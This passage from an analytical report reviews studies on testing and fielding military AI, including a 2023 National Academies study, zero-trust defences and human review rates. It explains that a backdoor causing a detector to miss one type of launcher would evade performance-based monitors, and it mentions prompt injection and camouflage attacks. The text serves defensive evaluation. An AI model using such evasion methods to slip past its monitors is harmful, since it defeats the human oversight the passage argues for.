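*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), an earlier National Academies study for the US Air Force, reached some of the same conclusions about simpler systems. A committee of scientific advisers considered how an enemy might corrupt the Air Force's AI. It found that research on attacks mostly used standard datasets that were inadequate for simulating attacks on operations. Defences protected against known attacks but not new ones, and often made a model perform worse. Nobody understood well how attacks would affect people and AI working together.

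The committee also found it "intractable" to test a model against every trigger that might set off a backdoor. It proposed that testers instead make a model fail through a simulated backdoor, then check whether a separate monitoring program detects the failure and responds. This is sensible, but its usefulness depends on the kind of failure. A monitor that checks for falling performance or for outputs beyond set limits could catch a backdoor that disrupts all of a model's outputs. It would probably miss one that made a detector overlook a single type of launcher, because detecting nothing is a normal output.

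Its other main recommendation was to apply "zero trust" to all of the Air Force's AI systems. Under this approach, every user, device and source of data has to prove its identity continually, even inside a military network. The committee was too optimistic in thinking this could cover "much, if not all," of the ways to attack AI. Zero trust can confirm that a picture came from the right camera, but not whether a truck in the picture was repainted to fool the AI. The committee itself warned that camouflage and deception would still work against a system with strong network security.

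Its complaint about standard datasets applies less now that DARPA's SABER exercises use real vehicles and drones. The effect of attacks on people and AI working together is still poorly understood, judging by Richard and colleagues, who left this gap open three years later.

Of the National Academies' 2023 findings, the one that has held up worst is that the attacks researchers study need unimpeded access to the model and so are unlikely to be practical against protected systems. This was already doubtful at the time, because the same chapter acknowledges that attacks can transfer from one model to another. Since then, the Pentagon has put language models on its classified networks, and prompt injection needs no access to the model at all. The National Academies also wanted testers and red teams to work closely together, which became harder after the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's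 independent testing office to halve its staff.

### The case for fielding and improving

One argument for fielding AI without certainty that it will work is that armies have always sent weapons to war with faults that tests had missed, and repaired them as crews reported problems. On this view, it is unreasonable to hold AI to a standard that no aircraft or missile has met, especially when an enemy is already using AI.

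Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that complete confidence in an AI system is impossible. In their view, commanders must decide whether a known error rate is acceptable for a particular job, and might accept more errors from a system that gives advice than from one that controls a weapon. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write in *Software-Defined Defence* that in Ukraine, the ability to update software quickly has affected results on the battlefield within months. They describe a mismatch between military hardware, which armies buy over decades, and AI models, which need to change in days or hours. A year-long test programme could therefore approve a model that the enemy learned to deceive months earlier.

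Both papers still support testing. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system can pass a field demonstration and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They want five kinds of evidence before deployment, including evidence that the system's users are ready. Sofia and colleagues want testing to continue throughout a system's life.

Older weapons were also uncertain, but the comparison with them is weaker when it comes to improvement. A mechanical fault may affect only some aircraft, whereas every drone running the same AI model has the same blind spot, and an enemy who discovers it can use it against all of them at once. A blind spot is also harder for crews to notice than a stopped engine, because the software gives no sign that it has missed a truck.

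How quickly an army improves the AI it has fielded depends on how much of the AI's output people check. Suppose a disguised truck passes a drone's camera ten times a day and the software misses it every time. If people review one in 100 of the pictures the software rejected, they will first see the truck after about ten days on average. If they review one in ten, it will take about a day, but they will have ten times as many pictures to review. If they review none, they may never find out, and the developers will have no fault report to act on.

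Browne and Bailey's distinction between advisers and weapons also needs care, because some advisers can do as much harm as a weapon. An adviser that suggests a poor supply route does limited damage, and the driver will soon report it, but one that leaves a headquarters off a target list or adds a school to it can do far more. Fielding first makes most sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, which is seldom true of choosing targets.

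Armies also don't yet have the methods to make continuous improvement safe. Sofia and colleagues propose that Europe set up adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027. Between 2027 and 2029, it would introduce certification that proceeds in steps as the software changes. By 2030, it would hold trials of the complete process, with people working alongside the machines in realistic conditions.
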